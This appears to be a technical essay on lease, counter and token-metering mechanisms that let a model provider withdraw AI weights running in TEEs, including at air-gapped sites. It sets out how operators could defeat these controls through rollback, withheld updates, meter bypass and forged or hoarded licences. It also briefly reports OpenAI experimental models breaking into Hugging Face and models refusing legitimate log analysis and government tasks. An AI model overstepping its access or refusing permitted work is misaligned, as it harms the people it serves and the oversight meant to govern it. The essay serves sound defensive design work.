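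Numbered licences work without a reply. The runtime remembers the highest number it has accepted and refuses any licence whose number isn't higher. *RFC 9124*, an IETF document on firmware updates for small connected devices, requires such a number in every manifest, the signed file that describes an update. The number may be a timestamp, which lets many offices issue updates without coordinating, but the device must treat it only as a sequence number, not as the time. However, the device has to store the highest number, so an operator who can restore an earlier copy of the storage can also restore a lower number.

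### Counters that only go up

A monotonic counter is a stored number that software can raise but never lower. If each saved record includes the counter's value, software can detect an older copy because its number is lower than the counter's current value.

*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes how a security service, PALÆMON, uses a counter. At start-up, PALÆMON compares the version number *v* of its database with the counter *c* and exits unless they match. It then raises *c* before accepting any request, so *v* stays lower than *c* until an orderly shutdown makes them equal again. If a second copy starts from the same database on the same machine, it exits because the first copy has already raised *c*.

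A power cut also leaves *v* behind *c*, and the service then will not restart. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) identifies this as a general problem with simple counters, because a TEE cannot distinguish a rollback from a crash.

Angel and colleagues avoid it by having the application save the new state, marked *c* + 1, before it moves the trusted record forward from *c*. If the application crashes between the two steps, it finds on restart that the saved state is exactly one ahead, and moves the record forward. If the saved state is behind the record, someone has restored an old copy.

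A runtime could handle licences in the same way. It would write "licence 17 used" and then raise the counter, and it would have to finish both steps before starting the model. An operator who cut the power between the steps could restore the old record and keep licence 17, but would not yet have been able to use the model under that licence.

Counters wear out because their memory can be written only a limited number of times. *Trust Management as a Service* reports that Intel's SGX counters allow at most 20 increments a second and that constant use greatly shortens their life. For another type of counter, Intel allows a trusted application 100 increments or resets per epoch, which ends at a restart or after 24 hours. *CRISP* (2024) finds TPM counters similarly slow and short-lived. It prefers a replay-protected area in eMMC flash storage, which lasts much longer and responds faster.

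These limits matter more for a database than for a lease. Hourly renewals need only 24 increments a day, well within Intel's limit. A busy model that raised the counter for every request could use 100 increments in seconds.

### The fuse budget

Some proposals would build licence checks into the AI chip itself, which may have no rewritable memory that survives a power cut. It can have fuses, tiny links that it can burn only once. Software cannot restore a burnt fuse, but the number of fuses is fixed when the chip is made.

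An ordinary ten-bit number can count past 1,000, but ten fuses can't, because a burned fuse can't be cleared. Going from 3 to 4 in binary, for example, changes 011 to 100, which clears two bits. Each step of a fuse counter has to burn at least one new fuse, so 100 spare fuses allow at most 100 steps.

If each new licence burns one fuse, a chip that must last *Y* days and has *F* spare fuses can accept a licence every *Y*/*F* days on average. Five years is about 1,826 days, so 100 fuses allow one licence about every 18 days.

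| A new licence every | Fuses needed for five years |
|---|---|
| hour | about 43,800 |
| day | about 1,800 |
| week | about 260 |
| 18 days | about 100 |
| 90 days | about 20 |

The fuse budget therefore limits how quickly the provider can withdraw a model. With 100 fuses and licences that follow one another without a gap, a chip that has just accepted a licence can run for another 18 days after the provider decides to stop it.

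The chip could save fuses by burning one only when it starts up. While it has power, it can keep a list of used licences in protected memory. Each licence would name the start-up it belongs to, so it would stop working after the next one. A chip that restarts once a month would use 60 fuses in five years, however often it renewed. An unreliable power supply could use up the fuses early, and the site would then need a new chip. The site would also need a new licence after every restart, which is a serious drawback if licences arrive by courier.

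### Counters shared among machines

Several machines can keep the count for one another. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed et al., 2017) does this for SGX enclaves, because a single machine can't prevent rollback efficiently. An attacker can break the protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. *ROTE* also performs significantly better than earlier systems that relied on a machine's own storage.

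Nimble offers a similar service to cloud customers. It keeps a ledger to which applications can only add entries. Small programs called endorsers, each in its own TEE, hold the latest entry in memory and have no function for returning to an earlier one. When an application restarts, it sends a nonce, which the endorsers sign together with the latest entry. The application accepts its saved state only if enough endorsers have signed and the state matches that entry.

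Using Microsoft's cloud storage, Nimble handled about 50,000 reads and 3,000 writes a second, and each write took about 30 milliseconds. A lease might need one write an hour, so Nimble is fast enough. Angel and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the core protocol is safe.

An operator usually owns every machine on its site and can switch them all off together. This is a problem for Nimble, which stays available only if no more than a minority of endorsers crash. If a site-wide power cut stopped all the endorsers, they would all lose their record of the latest entry, and the model should stay off until the provider confirms the state. Angel and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, a risk that cloud customers already accept but a model provider may not.

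A provider could run some of the endorsers itself, but only for sites with a connection. An isolated site that already has clock servers on backup batteries could also store the latest licence number on them. This would preserve the record through an ordinary restart of the model's machine, and the operator would need no extra hardware.

### Tying a lease to one machine

Device binding stops an operator from using one licence on two machines that have separate counters, which the measures above don't prevent. The broker writes the public key of the requesting TEE into the lease, and the runtime rejects a lease that names any other key. Only the original TEE's memory holds the matching private key, so a copied disk doesn't contain it. If the lease has to survive a restart, the runtime instead needs a key tied to the chip, plus a counter to prevent two copies from running on that chip.

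Binding makes repairs harder. Suppose an operator reports that a machine has failed and asks for a lease on its replacement. If the broker agrees at once and the report is false, both machines can run until the old lease ends. The operator would gain at most 36 hours of double use with the 24-hour lease and 12-hour grace period from the earlier example, but up to 90 days with a 90-day lease and no grace period. The broker could instead wait for the old lease to end, but an honest operator would have no model until then.

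A hardware counter can't simply move to the replacement machine either, because it normally belongs to one TEE on one server. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* concludes that moving it requires a trusted party's help. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) handles planned moves by including the counter's value in the migrated state. If the new machine doesn't load that value correctly, the process terminates. This method doesn't help after a sudden failure, when there is no running machine left to migrate.

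Honest operators also sometimes need to restore old data. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier defences treat every rollback as an attack, which prevents recovery from corrupted data or a bad configuration. The paper's system, Rebound, permits rollbacks that a policy authorises. A model's runtime could avoid most of the conflict between recovery and rollback protection by storing its lease record separately from the customer's files, so that restoring the files doesn't also restore old permissions.

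### The update that never arrived

A machine can use a counter to reject anything older than what it already has, but not to tell whether something newer exists elsewhere. Moran and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this on a device that has been offline for a long time. The attacker offers it firmware that has a known flaw and is newer than the installed version but older than the latest one. The device accepts the firmware as current because the signature is valid and the sequence number is higher than the stored one.

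The same could happen with the software that serves a model. Suppose an isolated machine runs version 5. Version 6 has a bug that exposes the decrypted weights, and the provider fixes it in version 7. An operator who wants the weights can install version 6 and never deliver version 7. At a connected site, the provider's broker would not renew a lease for version 6, but a local broker with an old list of approved versions would.

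Moran and colleagues say that the right defence depends on who the attacker is. If an outsider is tampering with the network, the device can show the owner an expiry date and ask for confirmation, since people usually know what day it is. If the user is the attacker, the device needs confirmation from an online service, such as a trusted time server. A provider that wants to withdraw a model has to plan for a hostile user, but an air-gapped site cannot reach an online service.

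The remaining option is to put an expiry date on each version, which works only with a trustworthy clock. Moran and colleagues make an exception for a product's final firmware, which they say should never expire. That makes sense for a thermostat, because its owner should be able to keep using it. A model provider should keep the expiry date on the final version too, because otherwise the model could keep running after the provider stopped supporting it.

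A stored list of revoked permissions has the same weakness. A counter can stop the operator from restoring an earlier list, but if the operator never delivers the June list, the May list is still genuine and doesn't include a licence revoked in June. Only a maximum age for the list fixes this, and it works like a lease term.

### When someone else can sign

All these defences assume that only the provider can sign a lease. Someone with the broker's signing key could forge one with the right nonce, number and device, and the runtime would accept it. A forged renewal can keep a running model going, but it doesn't contain the model key, so a machine that has lost power and erased its key still needs a genuine release.

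Moran and colleagues note that an attacker who breaks into an internet-connected signing server can use the signing key without stealing it, even if a hardware security module protects the key. They recommend keeping signing keys out of reach of networked devices, but a lease broker can't fully do this because it has to sign renewals all day.

The provider can limit the damage by delegating. It keeps offline the private key that matches the trust anchor, the public key built into the runtime's image. It uses that private key to sign a certificate, valid for 90 days, for example, for the broker's everyday key. Moran and colleagues recommend this kind of delegation because replacing a trust anchor is difficult and risky.

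A stolen everyday key would then work until its certificate expired. But if the operator forged a 90-day lease on the certificate's last day, the model would run for another 90 days. To prevent this, the runtime should end every lease no later than the date its signing key's certificate expires. To run its full term, a genuine lease then needs a certificate with at least as much time left, so an isolated site that needs long leases also needs long-lived signing keys. The check also depends on the device's clock, since a device with the wrong time can accept an expired signing key.

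A signature algorithm can also fail without anyone stealing a key. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so other providers can't tell from the announcement whether their leases are affected. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards use different mathematics and are also meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner.

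Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US National Security Agency told those who run national security systems to list their public-key algorithms and triage equipment that they can't patch. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, a reprint of the press release, adds that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase. If the algorithm behind a chip's attestation key were broken, a forger could imitate a TEE, and fixing this might require new hardware.

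Breaking the encryption that protects the key release would be worse than breaking the lease signature. The message containing the model key travels over the operator's network, where the operator can record it. If someone later breaks the encryption, the operator can recover the key from that recording and decrypt the weights without a TEE or a lease. Upgrading the encryption wouldn't protect messages already recorded, so key release should move to post-quantum encryption before lease signatures do.

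The new standards may also need replacing. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reviews separate results from Anthropic on the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards. The attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already impractical. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that each scheme can be replaced quickly. For a lease, the broker could sign with two algorithms and the runtime could require both signatures, so a forger would have to break both algorithms.

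Isolated machines are the last to get a replacement key. A site with a courier every three months could keep relying on a broken algorithm for three months after connected sites had changed, and a hostile operator could refuse the delivery. Even if the operator is willing, a machine whose trust anchor uses the broken algorithm would accept a forged replacement key as readily as a genuine one. The provider therefore has to install the second algorithm and its key before the machine goes to the site.

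## Can a lease count use instead of time?

A runtime can count the computation it performs even if it can't determine the date. A provider could therefore grant a usage licence, which permits a set amount of computation and expires when that amount is used up, whether that takes a day or a year.

The idea comes from proposals to control AI chips after export, where it is called offline licensing. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the US think tank CNAS, describes a licence that the chip uses up as it performs operations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or turns off.

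### A meter in the firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that could reach chips already in use through a firmware update. The aim is to make stolen or smuggled chips useless without a regulator's approval. Each licence is a small signed file containing a number of clock cycles, the ID of one chip and a licence ID. The chip handles it as follows:

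1. At start-up, the chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware, then looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the device ID in the licence matches its own.
3. It checks that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before.
4. It checks that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
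5. It records the licence ID, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
6. The meter runs down as clock cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. On a chip running at a steady 1.7 GHz, that lasts

10<sup>15</sup> / (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely approximate the time a chip is in use. An operator who halves the chip's speed makes the licence last 13.6 days but gets no extra cycles.

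A chip that ran continuously for five years would need about 268 of these licences. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds left. To cover five years with 100 fuses, each licence would have to last about 18 days, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip without secure storage could instead send the regulator a new request containing random data each time it starts.

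The design is open to physical attack by the chip's owner, who might tamper with the wires that feed the meter or disable the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. This difficulty is a reasonable defence against a smuggler who wants to train a large model, but it helps a model provider much less, because an operator who wants to keep one withdrawn model may only have to defeat the chips in one server.

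### Ten thousand small switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a hardware design that is much harder to attack physically. It spreads thousands of small circuits (security blocks) across each new chip. Each block controls something simple that the chip can't work without, such as a switch that routes data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control.

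Each block has its own allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the chip powers up. The block generates a random nonce and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block verifies the signature, adds to its allowance and then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the chip's results become faulty.

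A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up to 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. Each block holds only a public key, so an attacker who scans one finds no secret.

Petrie also suggests mixing in blocks that use different signature algorithms, and some that use no cryptography, which would keep working even if someone broke the signature algorithms. One such block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser. Its nonce picks out 50 of them, which a valid licence has to contain. After about 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know at most half the bits and would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 in each new request. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year.

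The design is awkward for an air-gapped site. Petrie says the nonces come to about 10 kB of outgoing data, which may worry operators who try to let no data out. With 10,000 blocks and the 128-bit nonces of the main design, the figure would be 160 kB. Licences could be delivered on physical media in an emergency, but the chip would have to stay on until they arrived, because a block generates a new nonce when it restarts.

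### Has anyone built one?

Both designs are chip proposals, and neither seems to have become a product. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. Ansari credits Petrie's security blocks with redundancy, but notes that they are exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

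*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) assesses firmware more favorably. It rates offline licensing as easy to implement within a year, with low resistance to tampering, and says it can work at air-gapped sites. But the one-year figure comes from Petrie's paper, so it isn't independent support. Petrie had guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six, without access to the chips' internal documentation.

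Other reviews are cautious too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most of the methods it surveys need years of research, and that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls research on hardware licensing for AI "nascent", but cites a related commercial product, Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock processor features.

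The closest recent hardware work is a student thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). It presents a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when it receives an authenticated message. Forzani verified the circuit for two GPU designs in RTL, the detailed code from which engineers produce a chip. The circuit rejects replayed messages and takes about 1,376 clock cycles to authenticate a new one. But it has no usage allowance that runs down, so an operator who blocked the message could keep using the chip.

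Even a finished chip licence would be a poor way to withdraw one model, because a licensed chip runs any model and refusing the licence stops everything else on the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly calls full-chip kill switches too drastic for many threats. Petrie mentions licences tied to particular weights as future work.

### Counting tokens

The runtime inside the TEE can count use, so a model provider doesn't have to wait for new chips. *MLCapsule* (2018) proposed this for small models on a customer's machine. An enclave checks its counter before each query against a limit the provider set when it installed the model, so the customer can't buy a few more queries at will. In another version, the provider signs a value computed from each query, which allows finer control but requires contact every time.

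Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a later working demonstration, AIGovTool, which lets the owner of a model lease it to a borrower who runs it in an Intel SGX enclave. Before each query, the enclave checks with the owner's server that the borrower has budget left. The owner can extend the budget or refuse to, and can stop the model from answering by shutting down the server.

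Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says the demonstration isn't necessarily deployable as it stands, because it runs on ordinary processors and still needs defences against some hardware attacks. It also can't run offline because every query needs the server's approval, which makes it more like a lease that lasts for one query.

At an offline site, the runtime has to keep the count itself, and the provider has to choose a unit. Requests are a poor unit because one may be a short question and another a book-length job. Tokens track the amount of work better, provided the runtime counts both input and output. The runtime should also deduct enough tokens for the longest possible answer before it starts, then restore the unused ones afterwards. Otherwise an operator could take each answer and crash the program before it recorded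 the tokens used.

Let *B* be the number of tokens left when the provider decides to withdraw the model, and *r* the number the site uses per day. Without further licences, the operator can use at most *B* more tokens, and the model keeps running for

*B* / *r* days

A site with 50 million tokens left stops after 10 days if it uses 5 million a day, or after 250 days if it uses 200,000 a day. If the operator leaves the machine idle, the allowance never runs out.

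Whether a token budget can replace a time limit depends on why the provider wants the model back. If the harm grows with volume, as with mass-produced spam, a token budget limits it directly, while a time lease limits it only if the provider knows how fast the site generates tokens. If one answer could do serious damage, 50 million tokens are far too many, even if the operator has to use them slowly. A machine with unused tokens can also still decrypt the weights, so the operator has as long as it likes to attack the TEE.

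For the same reason, the model has to stop completely when the count reaches zero. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance. At 1%, the busy site would still get 50,000 tokens a day indefinitely.

### Cheating the meter

An operator can tamper with a meter as it can with a clock, but a token counter inside a TEE has the advantage of depending only on the runtime's measured code. A clock relies on a crystal or an outside signal that the operator may be able to disturb.

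The more likely weakness is that someone could get output without the counter recording it. Petrie (2024) warns of chip workloads that avoid the usage check, and recommends tying the check to operations that happen often and are hard to disable. In a language model, the natural place for the check is the loop that produces each token. A provider would also have to look for other ways around the counter, such as a diagnostic function that returns the model's internal values.

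The counters built into GPUs are a weaker basis for measuring use. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset them, because they are meant for debugging. They could still serve as a cross-check, since 50,000 recorded tokens shouldn't take as much computation as 5 million. Petrie proposes comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if their readings don't match. At an isolated site, a false alarm would shut down an honest operator until the next delivery, so the runtime should tolerate fairly large differences between meters.

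### Saving licences for later

Licences that don't expire can pile up. Suppose a provider sends a site 50 million tokens every month, and the site uses 6 million. After a year it has 528 million left, enough for more than seven years at the same rate. If the provider then tries to withdraw the model by refusing new licences, the site can keep using it until those tokens run out.

Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. A model provider could go further and only refill the allowance up to a fixed cap. If the cap is 50 million and the runtime reports a balance of 44 million, the broker grants 6 million. Each grant must identify the report it answers, and the runtime must accept only one grant per report. Otherwise an operator could send the same report ten times and collect ten refills.

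O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a real-time clock to the chip so that a licence can include a date after which nobody can activate it. This works too, but it requires the clock that usage licences were meant to avoid.

### What happens to the allowance in a power cut?

If the allowance exists only in the TEE's memory, a power cut erases it. This protects well against replay, because the operator has no saved balance to restore. Petrie's 2025 blocks work this way. But after a power cut, an isolated site has no model until someone brings a new authorisation, even if 49 million tokens were left. A time lease that ends at every power cut has the same drawback.

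If the allowance survives a restart, the site can resume on its own, but the runtime has to save both the model key and the remaining allowance. The key must be encrypted so that only the same software on the same chip can recover it. The remaining allowance needs storage that the operator can't roll back, such as a monotonic counter.

Updating protected storage for every token would be slow and could wear it out. O'Gara and colleagues describe several compromises. A chip can keep the count in fast memory and use a capacitor's stored charge to copy it to flash memory when the power fails. It can also save the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, and use the capacitor to record any use since the last save if the power fails. Without a capacitor, an operator could cut the power just before each hourly save and leave most of an hour's use unrecorded. Their other option is to round the recorded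 use up at every start, so that any error counts against the operator.

A runtime could do its rounding in advance by reserving tokens in blocks. It raises the counter once, uses that block of tokens, then raises the counter again. With a budget *B* and blocks of *b* tokens:

- the counter has to rise *B*/*b* times;
- each power cut costs the operator at most *b* tokens.

A licence for 50 million tokens, counted in blocks of 500,000, needs 100 increments and loses at most 1% of its tokens per power cut. Blocks of 50,000 reduce the loss to 0.1% but need 1,000 increments. A rewritable counter could handle either number, but a chip with 100 spare fuses would use them all on a single licence even with the larger blocks.

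In Petrie's firmware design, a power cut destroys what is left of the current licence, but unused licences stay in storage, and the chip can load the next one when it restarts. If a provider split 50 million tokens into ten licences of 5 million, a power cut would destroy at most 5 million and the site could carry on. The counter would have to record only ten licences. A withdrawn model could still use all of them, so the provider has to count the whole set as outstanding.

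### Thirty days or 50 million tokens

A combined lease limits both time and use, and ends when either limit is reached. A lease of 30 days or 50 million tokens lasts for 30 days or 50 million/*r* days, whichever is shorter, where *r* is again the number of tokens used per day. A site that uses about 1.67 million tokens a day reaches both limits at the same time. The table assumes that the provider withdraws the model just after granting the lease, and that each site keeps using tokens at its usual rate.

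| | Busy site | Idle site |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 5 million | 200,000 |
| Time limit only | 30 days, 150 million tokens | 30 days, 6 million tokens |
| Token limit only | 10 days, 50 million tokens | 250 days, 50 million tokens |
| Both limits | 10 days, 50 million tokens | 30 days, 6 million tokens |

The busy site reaches its token limit first, while the idle one runs out of time. But the 6 million in the last row is only a forecast, because an operator who hears of the withdrawal can use the model more heavily. A machine that handles 1,000 tokens a second would get through 50 million in about 14 hours. The provider can be sure only that the site won't exceed 50 million.

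It would therefore make sense to base each site's token limit on its attested past use. The idle site could run on 10 million tokens, which leaves room for a busy month and cuts the worst case by four fifths. The busy site needs 150 million to reach day 30. If its operator can't get a refill before then, a limit of 50 million would leave it without a model for 20 days.

Each limit also works if the other fails, so the operator would have to defeat both to run the model indefinitely. If the runtime relied on a TPM clock running 32.5% slow, the 30 days would stretch to 44, but the operator would still have only 50 million tokens. If the operator bypassed the token counter, the model would still stop on day 30.

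The combination also allows an exception to the rule that a lease ends when the machine loses power. The provider could include a small reserve, say 2 million tokens, that the runtime may use after a restart without knowing the date. The reserve would have to be in protected storage and be available only once per lease, or the operator could get more tokens by restarting the machine again. It would last 10 days at the idle site and just under 10 hours at the busy one. A hostile operator could save the reserve for years, but would get no more than those 2 million tokens.

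## Why do air-gapped sites need long leases, and what does that cost?

An air-gapped site gets its renewals by courier, so a lease has to last until the next one is ready to use. Suppose a courier comes every *D* days, and *A* days pass between the provider's signature and the moment the runtime loads the lease. If the site also wants to survive *m* missed trips in a row, the lease has to satisfy

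*L* ≥ (1 + *m*) × *D* + *A*

A lease must last 70 days if deliveries are monthly, approval and transfer take ten days, and one trip is missed. Suppose the provider signs a lease on day 0 and the runtime loads it on day 10, after the site's security staff have checked the disc. The replacement should be ready on day 40, but snow closes the road and delays it until day 70. A 60-day lease would leave the site without a model for ten days.

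For a connected site, the same formula gives an *L* of about 24 hours if the runtime renews every hour, each renewal takes seconds, and the lease must last through 23 failed renewals in a row.

| Site | Time between deliveries | Approval and transfer | Missed deliveries | Shortest lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 1 hour | seconds | 23 | 1 day |
| Ship with a daily satellite link | 1 day | minutes | 2 | 3 days |
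| Weekly courier | 7 days | 2 days | 1 | 16 days |
| Monthly courier | 30 days | 10 days | 1 | 70 days |
| Quarterly courier | 90 days | 10 days | 1 | 190 days |

A grace period could supply some of these days, but a withdrawn model could use them too.

If the provider signs a 70-day lease every 30 days and decides to withdraw the model at a random moment, the model runs for another 40 to 70 days, or 55 on average. If the disc carrying the new lease is still in transit, the provider can recall the courier, and the model stops when the previous lease ends, 40 days after the new one was signed. Once the disc is inside the site, the provider can only send a stop order with the next courier, and a hostile operator can choose not to load it.

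The 70-day figure also depends on leases travelling one way, with fixed end dates, to a runtime that already has a trustworthy date. If each lease must answer a nonce from the runtime, the request leaves with the courier on day 0, the reply arrives on day 30, and the runtime loads it on day 40. One missed trip delays the next reply until day 100. Since the runtime counts the lease from the day it sent the request, the lease must last 100 days.

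### Ten weekly leases on one disc

A provider might try to get round the formula by signing short leases in advance. It could put ten weekly leases on one disc, the first valid only in week 1, the second only in week 2, and so on. Each lease lasts only seven days, but once the disc arrives, the operator has permission to run the model until day 70. If the provider withdraws the model on day 12, it can't get the unused leases back.

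An honest operator would destroy leases issued in advance if the provider asked. A hostile one could keep using the model until the last lease it holds expires. Issuing several short leases in advance instead of one long one therefore speeds up revocation only if someone other than the operator keeps them.

### Frontier models on isolated networks

Several governments and companies already run or plan to run leading models behind such a boundary. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that defence and intelligence users of Google's air-gapped cloud can search their own text, audio and video with Gemini without moving the data outside. *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Gemini is coming to Google's Cloud Dedicated, along with new security and encryption tools for European sovereign clouds,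 which aim to keep data and control within a country or region.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks and at the National Laboratories. Government staff use them for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. A classified network may connect many buildings, so a lease renewal could spread quickly once inside, but getting it across the network's boundary is slow.

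A lawsuit made public the terms for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), these limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the military used the model.

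### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The lawsuit arose because the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions. In March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its components to remove Claude within 180 days.

A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons, warning that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during military operations. At a hearing in May, the government still argued that the company might shut off the model at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

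Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it has "no back door or remote kill switch". Its staff can't log in to a Department system to change or stop a running model, and it can't push changes that the Department hasn't approved. It can influence a model only before deployment, and the government tests each version before using it.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. By then the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. Lin ruled the designation unlawful.

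That evidence suggests that Claude ran on the Department's systems without a lease that Anthropic could refuse to renew. If Anthropic had needed to renew the weights' lease every 70 days, it could not have made this defence.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government in a parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function, while the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

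The majority did not find a hidden switch, but Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In one of those incidents, Lin noted, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model. Katsas wrote that the Department reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

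Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court answered the kill switch question by reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives were noble but held that they made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, so a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product would not be a supply-chain risk.

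These rulings do not deal with leases, but a lease would give a provider more direct power than the one that troubled the majority. A provider can use training to make the next version refuse a task, but withholding a renewal stops the version that the customer already relies on. Disclosing the lease in the contract, or having a good reason to refuse renewal, might not protect the provider under the majority's reading. An expiry date that both sides had agreed to would probably be safe under Henderson's reading.

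In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association, calls the decision troubling and says it increases uncertainty for contractors. The decision may not stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

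### Why operators refuse an outside lever

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests how long a large organisation may need to replace a model. If the provider refused to renew a 70-day lease at the start of that period, the model would stop working at least 110 days before the deadline.

The military's worry also stems from a question an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department the company had no objection. Still, such a question would be much more alarming from a company that had to sign a new lease within weeks.

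A lease can also lapse in wartime even if no one refuses to renew it, because couriers may not get through. To keep the model running through five missed monthly trips, a base would need a 190-day lease. With a lease that long, the provider would have little power to withdraw the model quickly.

Secrecy is one reason for long leases, because each renewal request shows that a machine exists and is switched on. If the request also reports the number of tokens used, a sudden rise could reveal that an operation is about to begin. Claude Gov kept such information from Anthropic, which could see neither the prompts nor the risk scores recorded for them. An operator could hide some of the pattern by sending requests of the same size on a fixed schedule, but a usage cap based on past use would need the real token count.

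A foreign operator has to consider the provider's government as well as the provider. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both worldwide, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those models were hosted, but if a European ministry ran a US company's model on its own premises under a lease, a similar order could stop the renewals. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied, so a provider's goodwill offers little protection.

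The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares closed models to renting and open-weight models, which anyone can download, to owning. Its author works for Reflection, which signed an open letter supporting open weights, so it isn't neutral. It describes a case where local control was useful. When OpenAI's experimental models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, leading proprietary models refused to analyse the attack logs because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Refusing a task is different from being withdrawn, but in either case the staff would have needed a substitute at once.

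### Why providers want one anyway

According to the World Economic Forum article, nobody can recall open weights after their release. An isolated copy without a lease is nearly as hard to get back if the operator won't cooperate. When Anthropic disabled its hosted models in June, users everywhere lost access. An isolated copy could have kept running for up to ten weeks on a 70-day lease, or indefinitely without one.

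Providers also can't patch a delivered model the way they patch ordinary software. According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one completely. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in the old version, the flaw remains until the site replaces that version. A lease gives the operator a deadline for doing so. The deadline has to leave time for the operator's own tests, or an honest operator could lose the old model before approving the new one.

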